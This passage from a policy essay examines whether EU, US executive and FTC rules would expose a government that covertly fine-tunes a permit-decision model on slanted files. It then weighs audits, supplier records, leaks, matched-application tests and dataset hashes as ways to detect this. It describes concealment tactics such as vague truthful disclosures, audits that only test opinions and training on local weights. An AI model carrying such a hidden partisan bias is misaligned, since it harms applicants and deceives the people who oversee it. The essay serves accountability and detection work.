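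The EU rule would reveal even less about the permit office's own training. Under the European Commission's guidelines, an organisation that modifies another company's model generally takes on these duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power of the original training. Fine-tuning on a few thousand permit files uses a tiny fraction of that. Even if the office had to publish a summary, it could truthfully describe a slanted selection of files as an "archive of past permit decisions".

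The July 2025 US executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* applies to language models that federal agencies buy. It calls for truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, and bars developers from intentionally building in partisan judgments unless users ask for them or can readily see them. Compliance therefore depends partly on intent, but the order requires limited evidence of it. According to the Federal Register (2025), vendors may satisfy the transparency requirement by disclosing the system prompt, specifications, evaluations or other relevant documents. The order also directs the government to avoid requiring disclosure of model weights where practicable.

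The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, issued in December 2025, requires agencies to request a minimum set of documents, including an acceptable use policy. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* lists summaries of the training process among these documents and notes that the guidance expires in December 2027. In some cases, agencies may also request more, such as system prompts and safety filters, according to Lawfare, or information about pre-training and post-training activities, according to ExecutiveGov.

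Details of post-training, which includes fine-tuning and rewards, would come closest to exposing an unstated priority. But agencies don't have to ask for them, and a vendor could accurately write that it had "fine-tuned the model on historical decisions". The guidance also has vendors measure political bias, according to the Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts*, but a test of opinions could easily miss favouritism in permits. The larger limitation is that the documents go to the agency. An honest agency can use them to check its vendor, but citizens learn nothing from the documents if the agency's leaders want the slant.

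The third rule comes from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers. Its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would apply the existing ban on deceptive business practices to companies that market AI. In its announcement, the FTC (2026) said companies could be deceiving consumers if they distort a system's outputs for undisclosed ideological ends. The public had until 31 July to comment, and a later report, Mint's *‘Everyone should be deeply suspicious’* (2026), still called the policy statement a proposal.

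One of the FTC's own examples is a company "training a model surreptitiously to produce ideologically motivated distortions", quoted in Mondaq's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement On AI Accuracy* (2026). A company could avoid liability by disclosing its aims, but a line buried in the terms of service might not be enough. The FTC distinguishes such distortions from errors caused by the technology's limits, so it too would have to separate intent from accident. According to Mondaq, customers who fine-tune and deploy someone else's model would also risk enforcement. That could include a contractor working for a permit office, though consumer law is poorly suited to a ministry's official decisions.

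The FTC's proposal is narrower than its political language suggests. Moriarty (2026), in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, points out that it covers what companies claim about their models, not what the models write. A company could make its chatbot as partisan as it liked if it didn't lead users to expect otherwise. The FTC argues that every company implicitly promises output free of ideology by selling AI as a tool for solving people's problems. Moriarty considers this argument legally weak because the commission once refused to treat pure silence about a product as deception. It reasoned that such a rule would have almost no limits.

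The proposal would not by itself make any training records public. It would help an investigator through the FTC's power to demand internal documents when it suspects deception. Those documents could include the messages and dataset versions that the other two rules leave out. Whether that power is used impartially depends on the people who use it. Writing for the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, Noble and Tsukayama (2026) object in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth.

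The dispute over Colorado's AI law illustrates their concern. The FTC said the law appeared to coerce companies into altering their models' output to serve the state's ideology. Moriarty replies that the original version, since replaced, required protection against algorithmic discrimination and did not expressly require any ideological bias. According to The Gold Report, the FTC objects that both versions push companies to put avoiding discriminatory outcomes ahead of accuracy. But accuracy is ambiguous for a permit model. If the model was trained to predict the decisions of officers who favoured the party, removing the favouritism makes it less accurate at matching their record, so a government that wanted to keep the favouritism could call the correction a distortion.

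### Who could investigate an autocrat

All these rules depend on someone independent being able to demand evidence and act on it. In an autocracy, the ruler may control the auditor, the courts and the newspapers, so the evidence might have to become known another way.

An auditor appointed by the ruler could do harm without falsifying anything, by testing the permit model's opinions on taxes and crime, finding them balanced and never submitting a matched pair of applications. The ruler could then cite the clean report whenever a critic complained. Publishing the test files and results would make this harder, because outsiders could see what the auditor had not tested. Foreign lenders, who in the permit example already worry about favouritism, could make a loan conditional on letting an auditor of their choice run the tests.

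A foreign supplier may hold better evidence than the ministry. If the office fine-tunes a model through the supplier's online service, it has to upload its training files, and the supplier may keep them along with a log of who sent them. A court in the supplier's country could order the supplier to hand over these records, even if the ruler objected. But doing so would expose the supplier's own customer, and the supplier might have promised to delete the files after training. A ruler could also avoid the risk by downloading a model with public weights and training it on government computers, which would leave the supplier with no records.

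Leaks are a more realistic hope, since one engineer could copy a few thousand permit files onto a memory stick. But a ruler who dropped hints to hundreds of permit officers had hundreds of potential witnesses, while an AI administrator might need only a handful of engineers, whom the ruler can choose for loyalty and watch closely. The essay on secret loyalties argues that people, unlike a training process, can be deterred if the expected penalty exceeds the expected benefit. In an autocracy, engineers who weigh the two may stay silent, because the ruler can punish them for talking long before any court can punish them for obeying.

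The ministry would call a leaked dataset a forgery. If the base model is public, journalists could fine-tune it on the leaked files and submit the same matched applications to their model and the ministry's. Closely matching decisions, especially on odd details such as an unexplained bias against one street market, would support the leak. The journalists would still need messages or a witness to show who selected the files.

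A successor government could question everyone involved and open any surviving archives. When East Germany's regime collapsed in 1989 and 1990, citizens occupied the offices of the Stasi, its secret police, and stopped officers from destroying more files. The officers left behind about 16,000 sacks of torn paper, and archivists have since reassembled some of it. Training data on an overwritten disk usually can't be recovered. Trained models may survive in more places than the data, for instance on a regional office's computers, but investigators can't learn from them who gave the orders.

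New rulers also have a motive to make the old ones look guilty, and could slip slanted files into the archive before opening it. Hashes offer some protection. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters even one decision in it. If the permit office had to deposit a hash of each training set with its foreign lenders, investigators could later check whether the files they found were the ones the office registered, and the lenders would learn nothing about the contents. The old ministry might still have registered one dataset and trained on another. To check, investigators could retrain the model on the registered files and compare its decisions with those in the office's log.
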